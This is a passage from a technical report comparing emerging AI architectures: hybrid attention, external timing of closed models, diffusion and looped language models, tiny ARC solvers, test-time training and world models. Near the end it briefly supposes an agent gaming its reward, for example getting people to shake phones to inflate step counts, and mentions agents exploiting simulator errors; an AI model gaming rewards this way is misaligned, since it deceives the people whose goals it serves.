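Other evidence suggests that hybrids are weak at multi-step reasoning. Waleffe's hybrid matched the Transformer on average across 23 long-context tasks but had trouble with three that required combining several documents. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. Some questions require a chain of lookups. To find the office of Ann's manager, for example, a model must first find out who the manager is and then look up that person's office. The paper proves that a hybrid block with a single full-attention layer needs capacity that grows at least with the square root of the problem's size to handle such chains. The limit disappears if a sparse layer can search the stored tokens at least as many times in a row as the chain has steps. The proof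 covers individual blocks, and a real model stacks many of them, so it does not show that large hybrids must fail.

MiniMax and Moonshot tested different designs, so their results don't directly contradict each other. MiniMax used lightning attention, which lacks the delta rule that Moonshot used, and had one full-attention layer in eight, compared with Moonshot's one in four. Moonshot ran its controlled comparison at a much smaller scale than M2, so it could have missed a weakness that appears only at larger scale.

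MiniMax changed course again in May 2026, when it previewed sparse attention for its next model, M3 (VentureBeat, *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*). According to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the company's head of research and development posted a diagram with claimed speedups of 9.7 times for processing prompts and 15.6 times for generating tokens, both at a million tokens. These are MiniMax's own figures, and they don't measure accuracy. Still, sparse attention is a sensible response to M2's problems because it keeps earlier tokens available for later lookups.

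### What large models now use

Moonshot has since used its hybrid design in a much larger model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, introduced in July 2026. Three of every four attention layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index at launch, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. This is independent evidence that a hybrid can come close to the best closed models, but nobody can tell how much the hybrid design helped without a full-attention version of K3 to compare it with.

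Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure combines the effects of the new linear attention, a sparser mixture of experts, better data and a new way of passing information between layers. The last change alone had cut training compute by 20 per cent in earlier experiments, a 1.25x gain. If that held for K3, the other changes together contributed about 2x, and linear attention accounts for only part of that.

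Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses the same 3:1 ratio. Epoch AI reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash also replace the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones. These two models meet the architectural part of the test for a true replacement, but judging by their names, they are probably fast, inexpensive models rather than their developers' best.

### Measuring closed models from outside

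OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their architectures, but outsiders can time how long their models take to produce the first token, which requires processing the whole prompt. If full attention dominates the computation, doubling a very long prompt should nearly quadruple the wait, whereas with linear or sliding-window attention it should only double.

In September 2026, Epoch AI timed two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. OpenAI charges more per token for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Anthropic doesn't, which had suggested a technical difference. The prompts contained about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens of text from old books and asked for a one-word reply. Each began with a short passage that the provider had already stored, which made the timings less noisy. A unique number came next, so that the provider had to process the rest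 afresh.

The researchers switched reasoning off, sent requests one at a time and shuffled the lengths so that busy periods would not affect only long prompts. They fitted this curve to the waiting time in seconds, with x as the prompt's length in millions of tokens:

time = α + βx + γx²

They later added GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Linear term β | Quadratic term γ | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
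| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

The OpenAI models clearly have a quadratic term. For the four original models, two other statistical methods, which treat delays from busy servers differently, gave curves with similar shapes. Sonnet 5 is close to linear. At a million tokens, the quadratic term would account for only about 9 per cent of its wait, even at the top of its interval, whereas attention would account for 84 per cent of the FLOP in a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Opus 5's result is inconclusive because its timings were so noisy that its interval includes both zero and values close to Sol's.

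### What the timings can't reveal

Sonnet's nearly straight line probably means that full attention accounts for little of the computation, but many designs could produce it, including linear attention, sliding windows, sparse attention or some combination. Anthropic could also be assigning more chips to longer prompts, which would flatten the curve without any change to the model. The timings cover only prompt processing, so they don't show the size of the cache or how accurately the model recalls what it has read.

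A model can show a quadratic term without using full attention in every layer. For Llama, attention would take as many FLOP as everything else at about 196,000 tokens. In Epoch's fits, the quadratic term equals the linear one at about 690,000 tokens for Terra, 1.1 million for Sol and 1.8 million for Astra. OpenAI may therefore already use full attention in only some layers, as it did in its open gpt-oss models, which use sliding-window attention in the others. Larger feed-forward steps or more efficient attention software would also move the crossing point to longer contexts.

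Comparing two related models is more informative. Epoch's later measurements show the quadratic term falling 59 per cent, from 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol to 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At about 50,000 tokens, the newer model took 2.3 seconds to start answering, a second longer than the older one, but at 850,000 tokens it started 2.3 seconds sooner. These figures imply that the linear term rose from about 9.6 to 11.7. Faster chips alone would have reduced both terms, so OpenAI probably changed something specific to attention. It may have replaced some full-attention layers or found a faster way to run them.

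## Diffusion language models and networks that reuse their layers

Even with more efficient attention, most language models still generate one token at a time and run each token through every layer once. Diffusion language models generate many tokens at once, and looped models run each token through the same layers several times. Both usually keep ordinary Transformer layers.

### Training on masked text

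Masked diffusion is the most common kind. For each training text, the computer picks a random share r between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability r. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides:

L = −average of (1/r) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

The sum is over the hidden tokens, and the average is over random values of r and random choices of which tokens to hide. The weight of 1/r makes light and heavy masking count about equally. In a text of 1,000 tokens, r = 0.1 hides about 100 tokens and gives each a weight of 10, while r = 0.9 hides about 900 and gives each a weight of about 1.1.

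*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests two reasons why diffusion training teaches a model less per FLOP than next-token prediction. A next-token model learns from every token in a text, whereas a diffusion model learns directly only from the hidden tokens, which on average make up half the text. The diffusion model also has to learn to predict tokens in any order instead of specialising in one.

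### Generating in several passes

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, set out how such a model writes:

1. The program places a row of mask symbols after the prompt, as long as the desired answer.
2. The network predicts all the masked tokens at once.
3. The program keeps some of the predictions, usually the most confident, and masks the rest again.
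4. It repeats the last two steps until no masks remain.

A diffusion language model that writes a 512-token answer in 64 passes adds about eight tokens per pass. It predicts those eight independently, so it might start a city's name with "New" and finish it with "Angeles". More passes reduce such errors but take more compute.

In the basic design, every pass also reprocesses the whole text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one pass takes about as many FLOP as a next-token model with a key-value cache needs to write the entire text. Our 64-pass answer would therefore take about 64 times as many FLOP as the next-token model's. It could still arrive sooner, because a chip writing one token at a time for a few users leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle.

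Nearly all large diffusion models now use block diffusion, which reduces this waste. The model writes blocks of typically 4 to 32 tokens from left to right, fills in each block by diffusion and caches the finished ones. With eight users and blocks of 32 tokens, a chip processes 256 tokens each time it reads the parameters, close to the 300 or so that an H100 needs to reach its peak speed.

### From LLaDA to commercial systems

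*Large Language Diffusion Models* (early 2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.1e23 FLOP, some 4,500 times less than Grok 4's.

LLaDA was about as accurate as Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025). It also beat GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order, a task that suits a model trained to predict in both directions. But it performed worse than Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, according to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). That paper's model, iLLaDA, has the same number of parameters as LLaDA and the best average scores among the fully bidirectional diffusion models it was compared with. That group doesn't include the leading next-token models.

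The largest open diffusion models are much bigger. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. Even if every parameter were active and the model had trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 did, its training would have taken only 2.2e25 FLOP, about 4% of Grok 4's.

Companies sell diffusion models mainly on speed. Commercial systems include Mercury, from Inception Labs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' claims that commercial systems have up to 10 times the throughput of next-token models, and that open models of comparable accuracy have about 2.5 times.

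A developer can also convert an existing model. The diffusion model Dream, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5. Conversion avoids most of the extra pretraining, but it doesn't replace next-token prediction, which still gives the model its general knowledge.

### The extra compute when data is plentiful

An earlier scaling study found that diffusion needs about 16 times as much training compute as next-token prediction to reach the same loss when no training data is repeated. Wang's group trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters to test whether this still holds. Using the older way of scoring diffusion models, they got a similar figure of 17.8 times.

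That score overstates the loss, because it averages over random orders of filling in tokens, which the model doesn't use when it writes. Scoring the same models in the order they would choose, most confident token first, lowered the figure to 12.8x. Changing the design lowered it further:

| Design | Whole text at once | Blocks of 32 | Blocks of 16 | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
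| One network | 12.8x | 9.6x | 7.8x | 5.9x | 4.1x |
| Separate encoder and decoder | not tested | 7.8x | 6.3x | 4.6x | 3.0x |

To train on blocks, a single network has to process both a clean and a masked copy of the text, which roughly doubles the work per step. The design in the second row avoids this by giving the clean text to some layers (the encoder) and the masked block to the others (the decoder).

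Smaller blocks save compute partly by making the model less like a diffusion model. With one-token blocks, the model does ordinary next-token prediction, and with four-token blocks it can produce at most four tokens per pass. If training compute grows 5x a year, a penalty of 3.0x to 7.8x equals 8 to 15 months of growth.

The penalty might shrink with scale. If the fitted curves are extended from 1e20 to 1e29 FLOP, the whole-text figure falls from 12.8x to about 3x. However, Wang and colleagues regard their exponents as valid only within the range they tested. At 3e20 FLOP, losses were already about 1 per cent higher than the curves predicted, although the gap between the two methods was almost exactly as predicted. The experiments also used one random seed and the same learning rate throughout, so the small differences in slope may not be reliable.

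Faster generation could make up for the extra training. Suppose a model with blocks of 16 takes 6.3 times as much chip time to pretrain as a next-token model but generates text 2.5 times as fast. It saves chip time overall only if the next-token model would have used at least about nine times as much chip time for generation as for pretraining. A popular chatbot or a model that generates many attempts for reinforcement learning might reach that ratio. Converting an existing model would lower the threshold considerably.

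### When the same text is repeated

Diffusion models can outperform next-token models when developers run out of new text and have to repeat their data. Prabhudesai's team trained 100 models of each type on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens and a single epoch, next-token training was far better, with a loss of 7.07 against 10.65. Next-token training reached its best loss, 3.71, after 50 epochs and then began to overfit, while diffusion was still improving at 500 epochs, when its loss was 3.55.

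Repeated text remained almost as useful as fresh text for about 100 epochs in diffusion training, compared with about four in next-token training. The best diffusion models also did better on most benchmarks, including science questions, where they scored 69 per cent compared with 58 per cent for next-token training.

From their fitted scaling laws, Prabhudesai and colleagues calculated the compute C at which diffusion overtakes next-token training on U unique tokens:

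C ≈ 190 × U^2.174

| Unique tokens | Crossover compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.7e19 |
| 10 billion | 1e24 |
| 2.7 trillion | 2e29 |
| 200 trillion | 2.4e33 |

Only the first row is within the range of the data used to fit the formula. Taken literally, the formula implies that for a developer with 2e29 FLOP, diffusion is the better choice only if it has less than about 2.7 trillion tokens. With 200 trillion tokens, the developer would need about 12,000 times more compute before diffusion became the better choice.

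Ni and colleagues found earlier crossovers. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a total of 96 billion tokens, varying how many of those were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model with 1.5 billion unique tokens. Larger models crossed over sooner. More or better data delayed the crossover, sometimes past the end of training.

Their largest experiment trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 epochs. By the end of training, at about 1.5e22 FLOP, diffusion had overtaken next-token prediction on all the coding benchmarks shown. The formula predicts that this would take roughly 70 times more compute, though it concerns loss on web text rather than coding scores. Even if diffusion always overtook next-token prediction at a seventieth of the predicted compute, it would be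 better for a 2e29 FLOP run only with less than about 19 trillion unique tokens. Diffusion may therefore be more useful for scarce kinds of data, such as code in a rare programming language, than for a frontier model's whole dataset.

Diffusion also uses much more compute to get this benefit. Ni's team made a preliminary estimate that it needs over 100 times as many training FLOP as next-token prediction to reach its full potential. It eventually overfits too, if the dataset is small enough and the model is large enough.

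### Was the next-token model trained properly?

Critics argue that these comparisons used poorly regularised next-token models, which overfit sooner than they needed to. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with both standard weight decay and the much stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend for repeated data. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

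| Weight decay | Next-token | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion losses come from the older way of scoring, so they are a little too high. In Wang's experiments, exact scoring lowered the loss of whole-text diffusion by about 2 per cent. A correction of that size would bring 3.48 down to 3.41, so the two methods would be essentially tied. They were also close at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

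Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models of 0.6 billion parameters trained on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. The diffusion model averaged 48.1 on six benchmarks, and an ordinary next-token model averaged 46.8. Stronger weight decay raised the next-token score to 50.0. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised it to 51.3. The diffusion model was trained without either change, so the experiment shows that the original next-token baseline was weak, but not that next-token training is better.

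The two teams that favoured diffusion had also tried dropout and hiding some of the input. Prabhudesai's group found no improvement in loss, but applied dropout only to attention, where Gao's group also found little benefit. Ni's group applied dropout more broadly and found that it helped but did not close the gap. The results for dropout conflict, but the weight-decay experiment is the fairer test because both methods used the stronger setting.

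Learning to predict in several orders may still help in its own right. When Prabhudesai's team trained a next-token model on 16 different orderings of each text, its loss approached that of diffusion. Developers can use such ideas and still generate text left to right. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies this approach. A shortage of text alone is therefore a weak reason to expect diffusion to replace next-token pretraining by 2030, and faster generation is a better one.

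### What a loop costs

A looped model reuses the same layers several times on each token, unlike an LSTM, which reuses them from one token to the next. In a common design, a few layers process the token, a middle block runs r times, and a few final layers make the prediction. Each loop refines the list of numbers that represents the token. Researchers call this latent reasoning, because the model does extra computation without writing extra tokens.

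Looping adds no parameters, but the computer has to use the looped ones again each time:

training compute ≈ 6 × (parameters used once + r × looped parameters) × tokens

Anyone who estimates such a model's compute from its parameter count alone will get too low a figure.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what the extra work buys. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, keeping the number of layers each token passes through at 20. A four-loop model, for example, had eight separate layers, four of which ran four times. They then added the number of loops to the usual scaling law:

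L = E + A / (N_once + r^φ × N_loop)^α + B/D^β

If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46 (95 per cent interval 0.41 to 0.53), so a block that runs four times is about as good as 1.9 separate blocks but takes as much compute as four.

The table applies this result to a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters used once and 2 billion in the loop.

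| Loops | Actual parameters | Performs like an ordinary model with | Costs as much per token as one with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| 4 | 3 billion | 4.8 billion | 9 billion |
| 8 | 3 billion | 6.2 billion | 17 billion |

Looping therefore saves memory but wastes training compute, which makes it a poor choice for a frontier developer if training compute remains a tighter limit than memory, as in the independent analyst's hardware projection. The disadvantage persisted at about 4e20 FLOP, 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment. The four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 higher than the ordinary model's, a gap within the range seen in smaller runs.

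Better designs can narrow the gap. Adding a second parallel channel to carry information between loops raised φ to 0.65, which would make the hypothetical four-loop model perform like one with 5.9 billion parameters. Ordinary models might also get some of that gain. A popular shortcut, which trains only the last few loops directly, lowered loss by saving compute but made each loop less useful, reducing φ to 0.38.

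*Parcae* (2026) considers looping when a developer can't add parameters, perhaps because the model has to fit on a small device. In its tests on models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, the best use of extra compute was to increase loops and data together. Adding loops after training also helped, but with diminishing returns.

### The largest looped models and their reasoning

The best-known large examples are Huginn, a 2025 model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can vary its number of loops when it runs, and the Ouro models, released later that year. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, both projects trained models of up to about 3 billion parameters on datasets of trillion-token scale, and these models often matched much larger ordinary ones. Those comparisons don't account for the extra compute each loop uses.

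If a 3-billion-parameter model ran all its layers four times for each token, training it on 1 trillion tokens would take about 7e22 FLOP, roughly 7,000 times less than Grok 4's training took. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would still take about 700 times less.

Looping may help more with reasoning than with general prediction. Earlier work cited by Schwethelm's team found that, for the same training compute, looped models had higher loss and recalled fewer facts than ordinary models but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. This seems plausible, since storing facts takes parameters, while working through a chain of steps may need only repeated computation. But in the team's own experiments, differences on maths word problems were no larger than the variation between runs. These results don't show whether a large looped model would reason better than an ordinary one trained with the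 same compute.

### Tiny models for grid puzzles

Some much smaller looped networks attracted attention in 2025 for solving ARC puzzles. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) uses two linked loops, one inside the other. It has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples (before augmentation) (Kellogg, 2025).

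ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and removed parts of it to see which mattered. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives scores of 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. HRM's two-level structure made little difference compared with a Transformer of similar size. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that repeatedly refines the answer, especially during training. Learning from other puzzles helped only a little, and most of the score came from memorising solutions to the evaluation's own puzzles.

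The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified the design to a single network with about 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, and improves both over repeated passes. ARC Prize reports that TRM scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and that the winner of that year's competition scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM also depends on a separate identifier that it learns for each puzzle during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the correct identifier with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle raised the score by nearly 11 percentage points compared with a single attempt.

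TRM's results show that repeated refinement can help a model with very few parameters do well on a narrow task. But TRM must be trained on a puzzle before attempting it, whereas a language model can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle from the examples in its prompt. TRM also produces only grids, so a high score doesn't suggest that it could write a program or answer a question about history.

Training TRM took four H100s more than 48 hours, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 3e20 FLOP. Grok 4 used nearly 2 million times as much. TRM's training compute is still large for such a small network, enough to train an ordinary 7-million-parameter language model on about 7 trillion tokens.

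## Continual learning, world models and learning from experience

The designs compared so far learn mostly from a fixed body of text and stop learning before release. Some researchers want models that keep updating their parameters after release (continual learning), that learn by predicting what happens in videos or simulations (world models), or that learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Any of these would change how much compute developers need and when they need it.

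### Why new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores many facts in the same parameters, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil another. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. With a = 1 and b = 0, it correctly returns 1 for the inputs (1, 0). In a new training example, the correct output for (1, 1) is 3. The model returns 1, so gradient descent raises a and b equally until the answer is right, at a = 2 and b = 1. But the model now returns 2 for (1, 0). The values a = 1 and b = 2 would have fitted both examples, but they fit the new example no better than a = 2 and b = 1, so training on it alone doesn't favor them.

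Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Pretraining mostly avoids it by mixing many kinds of text in every batch. A developer can also mix old examples into later updates, but that takes more compute. If every new example needs nine old ones, learning takes ten times as many FLOP.

Mixing can't help once a network runs out of capacity. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google researchers, treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity must discard something to store something new. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes him calling forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm. That algorithm regularly resets a few little-used units, which mainly keeps a network able to learn new things. This doesn't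 establish whether it also preserves old knowledge in a large language model.

### Layers that learn while they read

Test-time training treats the text a model is reading as training data. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a Transformer that works like this:

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
2. The computer averages the losses and calculates how to reduce them.
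3. It updates the feed-forward steps in the last quarter of the layers and leaves the other parameters alone.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with its new parameters.

W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (average gradient of the loss over batch i)

W is the set of updated parameters and η is the step size. A 128,000-token text produces 128 updates. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model has to store earlier information mainly in the updated parameters. Each updated layer also has a second feed-forward step that stays fixed during reading, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

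Ordinary pretraining prepares a model poorly for later updates, because it minimises the loss of a model whose parameters stay fixed. Tandon and colleagues therefore perform the updates on every training text, measure the loss along the way and adjust the starting parameters to reduce it. This requires differentiating through the updates, which adds compute that the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token leaves out.

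Their largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens, or about 3e21 FLOP by the usual rule, some 170,000 times less than Grok 4. At 128,000 tokens it had a slightly lower average loss than full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. But it was very bad at finding a pass key hidden in a long text:

| Text length (tokens) | Share of text inside the 8,000-token window | Accuracy with test-time training | Accuracy with full attention |
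|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

If the test hides the key at random positions, a model that found the key only when it was still inside the window would get these scores. The updates apparently stored almost nothing that the model could repeat exactly. Its advantage in loss also came mostly from tokens early in the text and was small near the end, so better memory of distant text can't be the main cause.

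The updates do seem to improve prediction in general. In a test with 760 million parameters and 8,000-token texts, which fit entirely within the window, they cut loss from 2.827 to 2.805. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, that is equivalent to about 17 per cent more pretraining compute, before subtracting the compute the updates use. The advantage over full attention shrank with model size among the smallest models, then roughly levelled off. Tandon and colleagues expect the same trend in large production runs, an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

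*Titans* (2025), also from Google, adds a small memory network that learns to return each token's value from its key:

loss = |memory(key) − value|²

A surprising token produces a larger error and so a larger change to the memory. If the memory is a single matrix, this is essentially the delta rule used in some linear-attention layers, but a deeper network can store more complicated associations. The paper tests the memory as extra context, as a layer and as a separate branch, and reports that Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens. In the comparison at 760 million parameters, Tandon and colleagues found that a related key-value method reached a loss of 2.818, improving by less than half as much as training directly on the next token did.

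*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that the Titans memory recovered some of the information lost when the input was split into chunks. The model was more accurate with larger chunks but needed much more compute. Updating the memory while the rest of the network stayed frozen wasn't enough for useful learning, so developers probably can't get the benefit by adding such a memory to an already trained model.

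*Nested Learning* extends the idea with Hope, an architecture whose memory blocks update at different rates. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million, so that passing details affect only the fast block while lasting patterns also reach the slow one. The paper reports that Hope outperforms its baselines at continual learning and long-context reasoning, but it doesn't establish that Hope can keep learning for months without losing older skills.

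### When a longer context or a database is enough

Users often want a system to remember a document or a past conversation, which it can do without learning anything. A long context keeps the exact words. External memory stores text in a database and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) imitates Hope's memory levels with two ordinary caches of past prompts and responses, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. In a test of 310 prompts, 47.7 per cent matched a cached entry. Caching can't give the model a new skill, but the cache's owner can inspect it and delete wrong entries.

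Test-time training can save compute on very long texts. A backward pass through a quarter of the layers adds at most 1 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 2. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, full attention adds more than that on texts longer than about 110,000 tokens.

Memory is a bigger problem, because every conversation needs its own copy of the updated layers. In Tandon's 760-million-parameter model, those layers held 88 million parameters, about 12 per cent of the total. The same share of Llama 3.1 405B would be 47 billion parameters, or 94 gigabytes in 16-bit format, as much as a key-value cache for 180,000 tokens. Because each copy is different, the chip also can't read the parameters once and use them for many users. Updates are therefore most attractive for lessons spread over far more text than a context can hold, such as how a company writes software. For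 names and numbers, a long context or a search tool is more reliable.

Tandon's design has no full-attention layers, so it would count as a replacement for the Transformer if leading developers adopted it for their best models. It would not replace pretraining, because the model still learns by predicting the next token.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A world model predicts how a situation will change, often in response to an action. A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to spend capacity on details such as the movement of individual leaves. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 as Meta's chief AI scientist, avoid this by predicting a representation, the list of numbers that a network called an encoder computes from an image or video. In the video versions, the computer hides part of a clip and minimises:

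L = average |predictor(encoder(visible part), position of hidden part) − target encoder(hidden part)|

This loss would be zero if both encoders gave every video the same numbers, but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the target encoder is a slowly moving average of the main encoder, and training doesn't adjust it directly.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 this way on over a million hours of internet video. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the model reached 77.3 per cent accuracy on a motion-recognition benchmark and, with five guesses allowed, 39.7 per cent recall at anticipating the next action in kitchen videos.

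Meta then trained a version on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to predict how a movement changes the representation. To plan, the program compares possible sequences of movements, chooses the one predicted to end closest to a goal, makes the first movement and plans again. This worked on robot arms in unfamiliar places, with no reward and no training on the specific tasks.

The tasks were simple, however. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the robot grasped and moved objects using subgoals it was given in advance, so it didn't have to work out the stages of a long job. The paper also notes that the robot's abilities depend on what the representation captures. If the encoder discards a detail, such as a small crack in a cup, the planner can't account for it.

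Predicting representations could lower the compute needed per example. The survey describes the image version of JEPA as much more efficient than methods that reconstruct the hidden pixels. But developers have plenty of video to train on with the compute they save. A million hours is about 1/2,800 of the video that Epoch AI estimated was on the internet.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

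An agent can also practise inside a world model. The Dreamer agents, developed by a team led by Danijar Hafner, learn to predict what they will see and what reward they will get after each action. They then improve their behaviour on sequences generated from these predictions instead of in the real game.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a specially designed sequence of easier tasks. All the agents in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is 58 days of play, while experienced players need about 20 minutes.

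*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that obtained diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned from recordings and practised only in its own simulator. It did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had used 100 times as much data, and practising in the simulator worked better than imitating the recordings. Most robots face the same restriction on practice, because trial and error in the real world is slow and can break things. But a simulator is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training data, and an agent may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

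The model has 2 billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. Even a month of training on all 1,024 chips at 40 per cent utilisation would use about 5e23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

Scaling this approach up could take a lot of compute. Dreamer 4 represents each Minecraft frame with 256 tokens, which at 20 frames a second is 5,120 tokens per second of video. Epoch AI assumed 22 tokens per second when it estimated the supply of training data. Training a model with a trillion active parameters once on all 10 trillion seconds of internet video at Dreamer 4's level of detail would take about 3e29 FLOP, more than the 2e29 projected as feasible for 2030. A developer would skip most frames, but the assumed level of detail can change a forecast by a factor of over 200.

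### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun, now executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs, told a conference in July 2026 that large language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and touching things, and that a model without this knowledge can't plan reliably in the physical world. He also points to hallucinations, the false statements language models produce, which could be dangerous in fields such as healthcare.

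Many researchers disagree. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* mentions a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, and notes that some people at DeepMind, and many at OpenAI and Anthropic, still expect much more progress from language models. The models' benchmark scores have kept rising quickly, but most of those benchmarks test work done on a computer and are weak evidence of how well a model could control a robot.

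Developers can also train ordinary Transformers on video. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a Transformer world model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. The company says the model improves with more training compute but gives no independent test of that claim. Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. A better test of LeCun's argument would be to train a joint-embedding model and a generative Transformer on the same video with the same compute, then compare how well they plan in unfamiliar places.

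### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's game-playing systems, and Richard Sutton predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they reason that progress from human data alone is slowing, so agents need a source of data that grows as they improve. An agent would learn from its surroundings over months or years instead of training once.

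In a talk covered by NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of a baby crawling and examining toys, and said that language models can't generate knowledge through experience in that way. He also calls synthetic data "a big mistake". In his view, the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its knowledge against reality. The same argument counts against relying on a learned simulator without fresh data.

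AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best evidence for the argument. It started with only the rules of a game and random parameters. At each turn, a network picked out promising moves and predicted the winner, and a search used these predictions to look further ahead. The network was then trained to match the moves the search chose and the game's final result. AlphaZero beat the strongest programs in chess, Go and shogi without training on human games.

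This shows that human data is unnecessary when the rules are exact, practice games are easy to generate and the winner is clear. A later system, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules, but it could still play millions of games and receive a score. Neither system learned language, and AlphaZero had to train separately for each game.

Outside games, maths and code, reliable rewards are hard to obtain. If an agent meant to improve people's fitness is rewarded for the steps their phones count, it could persuade them to shake their phones. Human ratings cover more kinds of work, but people may prefer pleasant advice to good advice. Waiting for the true outcome is slow. If a project takes three months to succeed or fail, one agent gets four results a year, and a developer would need 250,000 projects running at once to collect a million a year. Even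 then, luck and other people's decisions would account for part of each result.

Learning everything from experience would almost certainly raise compute needs, because trial and error is a slow way to learn a language. Learning from experience takes much less compute when it starts from a pretrained model, which is how developers already use RL with verifiable rewards.

### Funding and results at the new companies

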